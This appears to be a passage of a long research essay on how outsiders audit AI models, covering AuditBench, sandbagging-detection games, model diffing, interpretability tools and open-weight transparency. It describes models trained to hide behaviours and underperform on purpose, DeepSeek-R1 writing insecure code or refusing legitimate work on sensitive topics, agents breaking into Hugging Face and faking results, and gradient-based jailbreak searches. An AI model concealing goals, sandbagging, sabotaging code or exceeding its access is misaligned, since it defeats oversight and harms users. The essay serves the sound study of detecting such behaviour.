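A success rate near 60 per cent also means that many models that pass an audit could still have a hidden behaviour. Suppose that 100 of 200 models have one, and that an audit catches 58 of them and never flags a harmless model. The audit would pass 142 models, and 42 of them, about 30 per cent, would have a hidden behaviour. Real audits could easily do worse, because every AuditBench model has something to find and the agent isn't penalised for making nine wrong guesses. On the hardest group, which combined conversation training with the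 stronger concealment, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Why "black-box" tools can still need the weights

Sheshadri and colleagues classify the best prompting tools as black-box because the tools don't read activations. But many auditors without the weights could not use these tools, so the classification doesn't mean that auditors can do just as well without the weights.

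The program that runs a chatbot normally adds markers to the text to show where each turn begins and ends. Text completion leaves these markers out. User sampling adds the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model write what follows. Prefilling puts words after the marker that opens the model's own turn. People who run open weights on their own machines control all of this text, but commercial interfaces often accept only complete messages and add the markers themselves. An auditor using such an interface is closer to the set-up that scored 35.5 per cent.

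This control over the text is a real advantage of open weights, although a developer could offer it without publishing the weights. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from this control. The plain tools gave just as much of it and were no better than chat, so the large number of varied prompts clearly mattered. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test having the second model write ordinary chat messages in the same way. Petri comes closest to that test, but it used a fixed set of scenarios, mostly about sabotage, which few of the hidden behaviours involve.

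### Evidence that the investigator wasted

The tools often produced good evidence that the agent then failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". The agent also never used one tool, plain text completion, in two thirds of the attempts that offered it. When it could write the start of a model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

Misleading evidence also drew the agent away from approaches that worked. Steering a model towards honesty, by adding a pattern to its activations, often produced false admissions of faults, which the agent then pursued. With Petri's results, the agent succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts to find models that defer to users who are wrong, compared with 17 without them. But it also sent the models far fewer questions of its own when it had those results, and it found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37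 attempts, compared with 60 when it had only chat.

In other cases the agent had the right clue but didn't see what it meant. For the model that cheats on coding tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out parts related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the model's solutions worked on anything except the tests.

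Some of this may improve quickly, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025 and a stronger agent might use the same tools much better. But the gap matters for open weights, because publishing them lets outsiders use every one of these tools but doesn't give them the judgement to interpret the results. The output of the researchers' sparse autoencoder and activation-reading tools needed several rounds of filtering before it was short and clear enough for the agent to use.

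### Models that underperform on purpose

AuditBench has no harmless models, so it can't show how often an auditor would accuse one. The UK government's AI Security Institute included some in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A model is "sandbagging" when it does worse on a test than it could. The institute gave auditors five models, of which two were sandbagging. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

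In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could use prompts and activations but not train the models. They were right about one of the five models. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three harmless ones of sandbagging. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and they were right about two.

| Method | How well it detected sandbagging |
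|---|---|
| Reading test transcripts and prompting models to admit it | poorly; it missed a sandbagging model and made harmless ones look suspicious |
| Probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations | better; they pointed to one sandbagging model on many tests, but distracting habits also set them off |
| Training on correct answers from the same test | best; one example restored full performance every time, but it sometimes improved harmless models too |
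| Training on answers from a different test | poorly; it failed when a model underperformed only on selected tests |

After the game, the researchers also had some success with sparse autoencoders and with probes trained on examples of sandbagging. By then they knew the answers, so this is weak evidence that the auditors could have won with these methods.

The auditors could recover a model's full ability by training it on the same test, even though they could not reliably tell whether it had been hiding any. Anyone with open weights and enough computing power can do this, but the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that outside testers of closed models don't always have access to training. The method needs examples of correct answers, which are hard to write for open-ended tasks. Testers who restore a model's performance also may not know whether it was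 deceptive, and deception could be a warning about its behaviour elsewhere.

Shenoy and colleagues later tried their adapters on the two sandbagging models. With the adapters, the models described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of responses, compared with 15.8 per cent for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. The difference is a useful signal where earlier methods had struggled, but the models did not correctly describe their particular sandbagging behaviour.

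### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Reviewers of ordinary software can read just the lines that changed. Researchers are trying to do something similar for models, called "model diffing". Developers usually make a chatbot by further training a general text-predicting model, and comparing the two versions may reveal what the extra training did.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both versions on the same ordinary web text. For every possible next token v, they subtract the old version's score from the new one's:

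Δ(v) = score in the new version − score in the old version

They then list the tokens that appear most often among the largest increases. If the extra training was about baking cakes, words such as "cake" and "culinary" may score higher even in text about something else. On models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases, without anyone guessing what to look for. The method needs only output scores, but it needs them for every token from both versions, which is easy with open weights.

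An auditor can also compare a model's weights with those of an earlier version. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that subtracts the old weights from the new and keeps only the strongest pattern of change. On AuditBench, it did much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but hardly better than the baseline on those trained on conversations. A second method in the same study compares output scores instead. It matched the first method's performance and can work without the earlier version, so having the weights didn't give the first method a clear advantage.

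It is also unclear which way of comparing models' internals is best. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), nobody had previously tested methods that compare weights and methods that compare activations against each other. Researchers had judged the leading weight-based method on whether it caught inputs that set off a backdoor, and the leading activation-based method on whether it helped an AI agent describe what a model had learned.

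All of these methods look for changes, so they are less help with a tendency that the earlier version already had. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) avoid this problem by comparing models from different companies. They train a network to describe two models' activations using some parts that both models share and some that belong to only one. When they compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a Llama model, they found a part belonging to Qwen that was related to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one belonging to Llama that was related to American exceptionalism. They could switch censorship of sensitive topics on and off by turning the Qwen part up or down.

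This is one of the better results for access to a model's internals, because nobody had planted these tendencies for the researchers to find or told the method to look for politics. In tests on artificial data with known answers, the method found more of the true differences than its rivals did, but it usually reported more false ones too. Its descriptions of the two models used about 131,000 parts, so somebody still had to work out which ones mattered.

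### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. That November, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that the model writes less secure code when its instructions mention certain topics that are politically sensitive in China (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025).

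CrowdStrike took 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details, such as who the code was for and where they were based. It tried 121 combinations of these details with each task and sent each prompt five times, making 30,250 requests in total. A second AI model judged the security of the resulting code. On a sample of 85 results that a person had also graded, this second model was 91 per cent accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

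Without the added details, 19 per cent of R1's code had serious vulnerabilities. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 per cent did. That is a 43 per cent increase, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50. Mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong spiritual movement also led to significantly less secure code. In one test, the website R1 built for a Uyghur group let anyone open the administrator's page. A similar request for a football fan club produced much milder flaws.

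Having the weights let CrowdStrike run R1 without the additional software that might filter or alter answers in DeepSeek's app and online interface. Whatever made the code worse therefore had to be in the model itself.

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. In some of these, it first wrote a detailed plan for the task, sometimes with pieces of code, and then replied only that it could not help. There was no outside filter, so CrowdStrike concluded that the refusals, too, came from the weights.

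CrowdStrike could not determine why politically sensitive words affect R1's code, but it thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to do so may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things. It might then write worse code in response to those words. Researchers have seen narrow training produce broad side effects like this in other models, but CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to tell whether that happened here.

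DeepSeek also released a smaller model, made by training a version of Llama on R1's answers. CrowdStrike found that political triggers often affected this model's code even more strongly than R1's. But *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller model states political falsehoods much less often than R1 does. If both problems came from the same associations, one might expect them to grow or shrink together. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two groups ran different tests. DeepSeek's training data would be much better evidence, but DeepSeek did not publish it.

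The finding supports the claim that outsiders can discover serious flaws in open models. However, CrowdStrike found this one by guessing which words might matter and testing them thousands of times, so it would have missed a trigger that nobody thought to try. The company acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate.

### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

Most of the evidence about auditors comes from models that researchers altered deliberately, and these may be unusually easy to audit. Training a model on one narrow subject can leave obvious traces. Kocher and colleagues cite an argument that such models are unrealistically easy to detect, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerge more diffusely. The difference between AuditBench's document-trained and conversation-trained models shows how much an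 audit's result can depend on how the behaviour was planted.

There are also reasons to think that planted behaviours are harder to find. Researchers train their test models to hide what they do, while a fault that appears by accident may be in plain view. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that decided for itself to fail a test might reason about it in writing, where an auditor could read it. Their models did not need to reason this way, because the researchers had trained them directly to underperform. On the other hand, a model with its own reasons to hide might adapt to the auditors' methods. A malicious developer could also use a kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and her colleagues proved no efficient test can detect in some simple models.

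Because these arguments conflict, tests on faults that nobody planted for research are especially useful. Casademunt and colleagues ran such a test using the censorship in Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they contain the information. The researchers wrote 90 questions and collected more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against.

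The methods that most reliably produced more truthful answers were leaving out the chat markers, showing the model examples of truthful answers, and training it to be honest about unrelated subjects. The strongest of these also worked on the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. None of the methods removed every false answer. AuditBench's most successful tool also leaves out the chat markers, which is some reason to trust the benchmark's results. But Casademunt and colleagues knew which subjects the models censored and what the true answers were, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal would know neither.

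Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, offer a way to test a suspicion without knowing what triggers the behaviour. They train a model on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour, but allow only a small random fraction of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. They measure this with a ratio:

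R = strength of the behaviour after limited training ÷ strength after full training

The researchers tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a released model that sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot. Their ordinary test prompts did not bring out this habit, and other researchers had found it only through a large automated search. With 5 per cent of the trainable weights free to change, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the search had not found. The method also picked out a tendency in Google's Gemma 3 to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation.

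The difference disappears if too few or too many of the weights can change. Kane and colleagues have also not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. An auditor who uses it doesn't have to guess the trigger, but still has to think of the behaviour, write examples of it and have permission to train the model.

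## What does access to the weights make possible?

Outsiders could not have done most of these auditing experiments on a closed model. The best argument for open weights is that they let people experiment on a model even when nobody can understand it by reading the weights.

In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk mostly about the risks of such models, Casper (2025) said that open weights "enable a lot of safety research" and that the benefit is hard to overstate.

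### Reading activations

Commercial interfaces take in text and return text. Some also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, or let customers fine-tune a model. A researcher who has the weights can also stop the calculation at any point and record the activations. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a widely studied model with 8 billion weights, each of the 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. The researcher can enter a prompt and record these numbers exactly, but they come without labels for what they represent.

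One way to interpret them is to train a probe to look for one kind of information. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers its users' politics. The researcher collects conversations in which users have said they are conservative or liberal, records a list of activations h for each, and adjusts the numbers v and c until

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·h + c))

is close to 1 for conservatives and close to 0 for liberals. If the probe also works on new conversations, the activations contain the information.

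*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains how an auditor might test a model for political sycophancy. An auditor who can only chat with the model can collect answers that don't pander to either side, but a later answer could still pander. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations which side a user was on, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics.

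Auditors will rarely get such a clean result, because a capable model almost certainly registers something the user has just written. A probe can also fail because it is too simple or reads the wrong layer. If it succeeds, the model may still not use the information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that between 2016 and 2019 researchers compiled a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but warn that people still need to think carefully about what the presence of information proves.

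With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher doesn't have to choose what to look for. The researcher feeds in activations from millions of tokens, and training produces a long list of patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, such that

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where almost all the a's are zero for any one token. The researcher, or more often another AI model, then looks at the passages that activate each pattern most and gives it a label.

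Barez and colleagues list several known faults of the method. Some patterns never activate, others duplicate each other or split one concept into pieces, and two training runs on the same model can produce different patterns. An auditor who finds no pattern labelled "deception" therefore can't conclude that the model never deceives.

### Finding what causes an answer

Researchers can also trace which parts of a model contributed to a particular answer. In a common exercise, they give a model a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" and see whether it continues with a number above 41. In 2023, researchers partly worked out how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 117 million weights, does this. Goodfire later used the same exercise to try out circuit tracing, a newer method from Anthropic.

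Circuit tracing starts with a second network that imitates the model's neurons but has parts that are easier to label. For a given prompt, the program calculates how much each part contributed to later parts and to the final answer. The result is a diagram for that one prompt. Because the diagram describes an imitation, researchers have to check it by changing the original model.

They do this by switching parts off or turning them up. If d is a pattern, they replace the activations h with

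h′ = h + s·d

where a positive s amplifies the pattern and a negative s suppresses it. They can also set individual neurons directly. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer to 10. The model's next word was "lie".

An experiment like this can show that a part affects the answer, which a probe cannot. However, the same neurons may do other things. Setting them to 10 might put the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce, so the result doesn't prove that the neurons cause the model to write "lie" in normal use.

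### Attacking, retraining and repeating

Anyone with the weights can calculate gradients, which measure how the output would change if each number in the calculation changed slightly. Training uses gradients to improve a model, and auditors can also use them to find prompts that make it fail. They choose an answer that the model should refuse to give, and a program uses the gradients to keep changing the prompt so that answer becomes more likely. The result is often a string of gibberish that gets past the model's safeguards.

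People would be very unlikely to find such strings by hand. If the search finds nothing, though, a different search might still succeed. Casper and colleagues also point out that several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on an open model. So open weights have helped people find flaws in closed models too, although attackers can use the same technique.

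An auditor with access to the weights can alter a model by retraining it on examples. This can restore abilities that the developer tried to remove or expose hidden ones, as it did with the AI Security Institute's sandbagging models. It matters especially for open models because anyone who downloads one can retrain it too. But retraining may also teach the model something new, which makes it hard to know what the original would have done.

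A downloaded model also stays the same, so other people can repeat a test years later or run the same text through an old version and a new one. With closed models, the company controls which versions remain available. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The withdrawal was good for users, but outside researchers cannot run that version to study what went wrong. Results from a downloaded copy, however, may not apply to later versions or to a company's own service, which can add instructions and filters.

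### Why Llama put 9.11 above 9.9

In 2024 people noticed that many chatbots, when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was larger, answered 9.11. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, investigated the mistake in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described every neuron in an AI model, about 459,000 in all. For each neuron, they collected the passages that activated it most strongly, then used a second AI model they had trained for the purpose to summarise those passages in English. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, they report that the descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. Transluce published all the descriptions as a database.

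If Anyone Builds It recounts an experiment in which researchers asked Llama whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it wrongly chose 9.11. The researchers then looked up which neurons had been most active, especially on the word "bigger". Some were associated with the attacks of 11 September 2001, with dates in general, or with Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and Bible verses, Llama gave the right answer.

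The database worked a little like the text search a programmer uses to find a fault in source code. Other people could use it too, and one user reported that Llama had counted no r's in "berry" while neurons related to rupees, often written "Rs", were active. When the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly counted two.

Yudkowsky says he applauded the Transluce demonstration because he had never seen anyone directly debug a language model's thinking. He also says the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program, and that knowing a little about millions of activations is different from knowing everything about one.

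A second study of the same weights, *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025), produced a different explanation. It found that the mistake depended on the layout of the prompt. When the question followed a "Q:" and the answer an "A:", the model always said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.8. With a plainer layout, it never did. Sandoval ran each version 1,000 times, but the repeats add little evidence because the model was set to choose the most likely token every time and should have given the same answer to the same prompt.

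Sandoval then copied activations from successful runs into failing ones. Copying the whole output of a layer produced gibberish. Copying only the output of the attention calculations in layer 10 corrected the answer, and copying in the other direction caused the mistake. Copying from any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered attention heads was enough to correct the answer, while copying from the odd-numbered heads never worked.

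Sandoval suggests that transformers may generally divide work between even and odd heads. One mistake in one model is weak evidence for this, since nothing in the architecture treats even-numbered heads differently. Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers, and the question-and-answer layout caused the mistake in two of them. The repair worked for one of those pairs, 9.8 and 9.11, but failed for the other, 10.9 and 10.11.

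Both explanations could be partly right if the layout affects how much influence the date neurons have. Sandoval also cites a third idea, that models store numbers digit by digit instead of by value. Researchers have not settled even this small question, but they can keep working on it because they all have the same model.

### Comparing Chinese and American models

Jiralerspong and Bricken also needed published weights to compare Qwen3-8B and Llama. They found a pattern for the politics of each model's country. When they turned up Qwen's pattern for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, Qwen answered a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda. When they transferred the pattern to Llama, it had almost no effect on Llama's answers.

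Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the analysis to see whether it would find the same patterns. The Chinese pattern appeared in all five runs, and the American exceptionalism pattern appeared in four. Narrower patterns, about subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three.

The researchers also compared OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B with a small DeepSeek model, and again found a pattern for Communist Party alignment in the Chinese model. This is limited confirmation, because DeepSeek had built its model from Qwen3-8B. In OpenAI's model, they found a pattern for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they turned the pattern down, the model tried to write out song lyrics but mostly made them up. Turning it up made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

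Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political differences, but they hadn't known about this one, so it is better evidence that access to a model's internals can reveal something nobody was looking for. But most of the differences the method flagged turned out not to matter.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) adds that the method cannot determine whether a developer trained the model to behave a certain way or the model picked up the pattern from its data. The study came from Anthropic's Fellows programme. Anthropic, a leading developer of closed models, says that all interpretability research in the programme uses open models, which means the researchers rely on weights that other companies have published.

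### Tools that anyone can use

Researchers used to build most of these tools themselves. Google DeepMind has now published Gemma Scope, a large collection of ready-made sparse autoencoders and similar networks for its open Gemma models. Sandoval used a comparable public set for Llama.

People can browse many of these on the online platform Neuronpedia without writing code. A typical page covers pattern 9,284 in layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, which AI models have labelled "bible scriptures" and "sections of text with bible verses being quoted". In November 2026, Neuronpedia listed 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. It also has tools for steering models and tracing circuits.

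For larger models, researchers can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service funded by the US National Science Foundation. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, a researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer with a free program called NNsight, which turns it into instructions about which activations to read or change. NDIF's servers carry out the instructions on a model they have already loaded and send back only the results. Many researchers can share one copy of a model, which saves each the cost of running their own. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* reports that more than 100 universities and laboratories are involved.

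### Hardware, specialists and small models

Hardware is still a serious obstacle. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that a model with 530 billion weights needs a terabyte of memory on graphics processors just to run. Kimi K3's files, at 1.56 terabytes, would fill 20 processors with 80 gigabytes each, and a researcher would need more memory to record anything. Newer processors hold more, but few university groups have enough of them to spare.

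Experiments also need storage space. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their networks on activations from 100 million pairs of tokens. Storing activations from one layer of K3 for 100 million tokens would take about 1.4 terabytes, nearly as much as the model itself. The largest model that NDIF advertises is Llama 3.1 405B, which has about a seventh as many weights as K3.

Partly for this reason, researchers concentrate on small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Better open models were available by February 2023, but 60.6 per cent of the papers published since then studied only models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

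The survey ends in 2024, but the pattern has continued. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses four models chosen to represent a range of sizes, and the largest is Llama 3.1 8B. *MIB* warns that the smallest, GPT-2 Small, may work in a qualitatively different way from larger models. Llama 3.3 70B was the largest model on Neuronpedia when it was added. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract by NDIF's developers, still describes most studies as limited to small models by computing costs.

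Interpretability also has few researchers. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that in early 2025 the field had about 0.1 per cent as many people, and 0.01 per cent as much money, as work on making AI more capable. These are rough guesses by people who want more funding for the field, and AI agents now do some of the work that specialists did then. Still, the "many eyes" argument for open source assumes that enough qualified people will look, and only a few people have both the skills and the equipment to look inside the largest open models.

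### Can auditors get this access without publication?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should not have to rely on black-box access. A finite number of questions can reveal failures but can't rule out others, and the results depend on which questions the auditors think of. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying problem. White-box methods are imperfect, but they give auditors more ways to search for faults and a better chance of finding their causes.

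*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a partly different case. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but also describes real advantages: black-box tests work on any type of model, measure what the system will do in practice, and carry less risk of leaking the model. AuditBench gives this view some support, since its most successful tools relied on prompting, though of a kind that many commercial interfaces don't allow.

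Casper and colleagues' argument is about access, which developers can give without publishing anything. In structured access, a developer lets chosen outsiders study a model closely but keeps the weights on its own servers. The table below, based on Casper and colleagues' comparison, shows what auditors can do with each kind of access.

| | Text only | Text and output probabilities | Structured access to the internals | The weights themselves |
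|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run test questions and write attacks by hand | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Use probabilities to guide attacks | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Use gradients, study activations or fine-tune | no | no | yes | yes |
| Copy the model | no | no | no | yes |

A developer could provide this access through a special interface. NDIF already offers a similar one for open models, which lets users change a model's activations without a copy of the weights. In another arrangement, auditors write tests on a mock version of the model, and the developer runs them on the real one.

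Developers could also invite auditors to work at their offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could protect secrets, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues think employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire a developer's employees.

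Some information that looks harmless, such as the results of multiplying weights by activations, might let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Developers would therefore have legitimate reasons to refuse some requests, but they could also use security as an excuse. Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over these refusals.

### METR at OpenAI

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried on-site access in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days but let them return twice. They could study the agents' written reasoning, which outsiders don't normally see. METR says its report notes every redaction by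 OpenAI that was important to its conclusions.

The investigators had deep access in some ways, but they could not run the internal model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had to work from records of what it had already done, and could not question it or change the circumstances to see whether it would behave differently. If the agents had used an open model, any team with enough computing power could have tried to repeat the incident in a safe environment.

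According to The Decoder, METR has since asked for more access, so that outside experts can run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Companies have also given METR access outside emergencies, sharing models and unpublished information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

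All of this depended on the companies' permission. OpenAI decided whom to invite, how long they could stay and what they could see. The investigators may have judged independently, but an organisation that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be careful, and nobody else can check its work on the same evidence. Sandoval didn't need permission from Meta or Transluce to re-examine Llama's mistake, and anyone can download the model to test Sandoval's explanation.

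A law could make auditors less dependent on companies' permission by requiring companies to admit qualified ones, as financial law does, but only a few teams would get access. Publishing weights, though, doesn't help with models that developers keep to themselves, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Structured access may be the only realistic way for outsiders to investigate such a model, especially if it is too dangerous to release.

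Developers also can't take back weights they have published. People were downloading OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, and OpenAI can't recall those copies. Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to remove safeguards.

More access would not by itself solve the problem of interpretation, which the developers of closed models also face. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's engineers could explain what every number in the program meant because they had put it there for a reason. OpenAI's engineers cannot do that for GPT-6, and an auditor with the same access would start with the same unlabelled numbers.

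## What do published weights leave out about how a model was made?

A model's weight files don't record which texts the developer trained it on, how much electricity the training used or which safety tests the model failed. Outsiders usually learn these things only if the developer discloses them. Disclosure is the least demanding kind of transparency because it doesn't require anyone to understand the weights, yet several of the best-known developers of open-weight models disclose very little.

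### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 AI companies on how much they tell the public about their flagship models. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the index, and this third edition was published in December 2025. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and which uses the company forbids.

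A company earns a point for each indicator that its published information satisfies. Two researchers judge each indicator independently, and the company can then contest the result or publish more. One of the points is for releasing the weights, but no point is available for explaining what they compute.

| Company | Flagship model | Weights public? | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | yes | 95 |
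| Writer | Palmyra X5 | no | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | yes | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | no | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | no | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | no | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | no | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | yes | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | yes | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | no | 18 |
| Midjourney | V7 | no | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | no | 14 |

The five companies with open flagship models average 50 points, and the other eight average 35. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness correlates with transparency but isn't sufficient for it. Writer's score suggests that openness isn't necessary for transparency either.

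The correlation depends heavily on IBM. Without IBM, the open developers' average falls to 39. The median open developer, DeepSeek, scores 32, below the closed developers' median of 37. Someone who picked a company from the table because it published its weights could easily pick one that discloses less than Google or Anthropic.

Publishing weights reveals some facts almost automatically, such as a model's size and architecture. All five open developers earned at least three of the four points for basic information about the model, while six of the eight closed ones earned none. But publishing weights doesn't help with other subjects, such as risks and the amount of data used. Alibaba earned none of the five points for disclosing risks, and DeepSeek and Meta earned one each, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned three each. Even AI21 Labs, with the third-highest score, did not disclose how much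 data it had used.

Some low scores may partly reflect how the researchers collected the information. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and they generally scored higher than Alibaba, DeepSeek and four others, for which the researchers had to search for published information themselves. That can't explain Meta's low score, because Meta submitted a report.

### From a clear lead to a divided group

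The gap between open and closed developers was much clearer when the index began in October 2023. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) ranked all three open developers among the top four of ten companies. On average, open developers earned 53 per cent of the points for disclosing what went into their models, compared with 9 per cent for closed developers. Two of the three, Hugging Face and Stability AI, had released their training data as well as their weights, so the open developers' lead was not due to open weights alone.

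*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that by May 2024 the median open developer was only 5.5 points ahead of the median closed one. The researchers had asked companies to submit reports for the first time, and many published new information as a result. That information accounted for roughly half the points of three closed developers, Aleph Alpha, Writer and AI21 Labs (whose flagship model was then closed).

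The companies' average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The researchers made the test harder in 2025 and kept only nine of the original indicators unchanged, so that year's scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost only two to six points, while Meta fell from 60 to 31. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) notes that Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, but the researchers had scored one of its open models the first time and a closed one the second.

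The group of open developers also changed. Meta is the only company that counted as open in all three editions. Hugging Face and Stability AI were no longer in the index by 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had joined it, as scoring poorly despite releasing their weights. The three editions are therefore weak evidence that open developers in general have become more secretive, but better evidence that whether a company publishes weights is a poor guide to what else it will publish.

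### Why companies withhold data

Training data is one of the topics companies disclose least about. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this to the legal risk that a company may face if it reveals data containing copyrighted, private or illegal material. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle one copyright case. They also suggest that companies keep quiet about computing power because they see it as a competitive advantage.

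The researchers offered these explanations, but companies that declined to take part in the 2025 index gave other reasons. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses, and a third said it was too busy.

IBM also sells to businesses, and it earned every point for disclosing what went into its model. According to Stanford University, it was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for others to replicate them, and to give outsiders such as auditors access to the data. IBM advertises the safety and governance of its models to business customers, who may worry about their own liability if a supplier trained on pirated material. Companies evidently have some choice about disclosure despite the legal risk, though some may be unable to disclose as much safely because they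 already hold data that would get them sued.

### "Open" as a selling point

Critics call it "open-washing" when a company describes a model as open but withholds much of what people need to study or reproduce it. Sapkota, Raza and Karkee (2025) make this charge in *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility*, a review of more than 100 language models. They found that even models labelled open source often come without the training data or code.

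The label can mislead people whether or not companies intend it to, and the review doesn't establish their intent. The vocabulary is confusing even within the review, which first says that Meta's Llama "aligns with the open-source paradigm", then a few paragraphs later uses Llama as its main example of a model with open weights but proprietary data and code.

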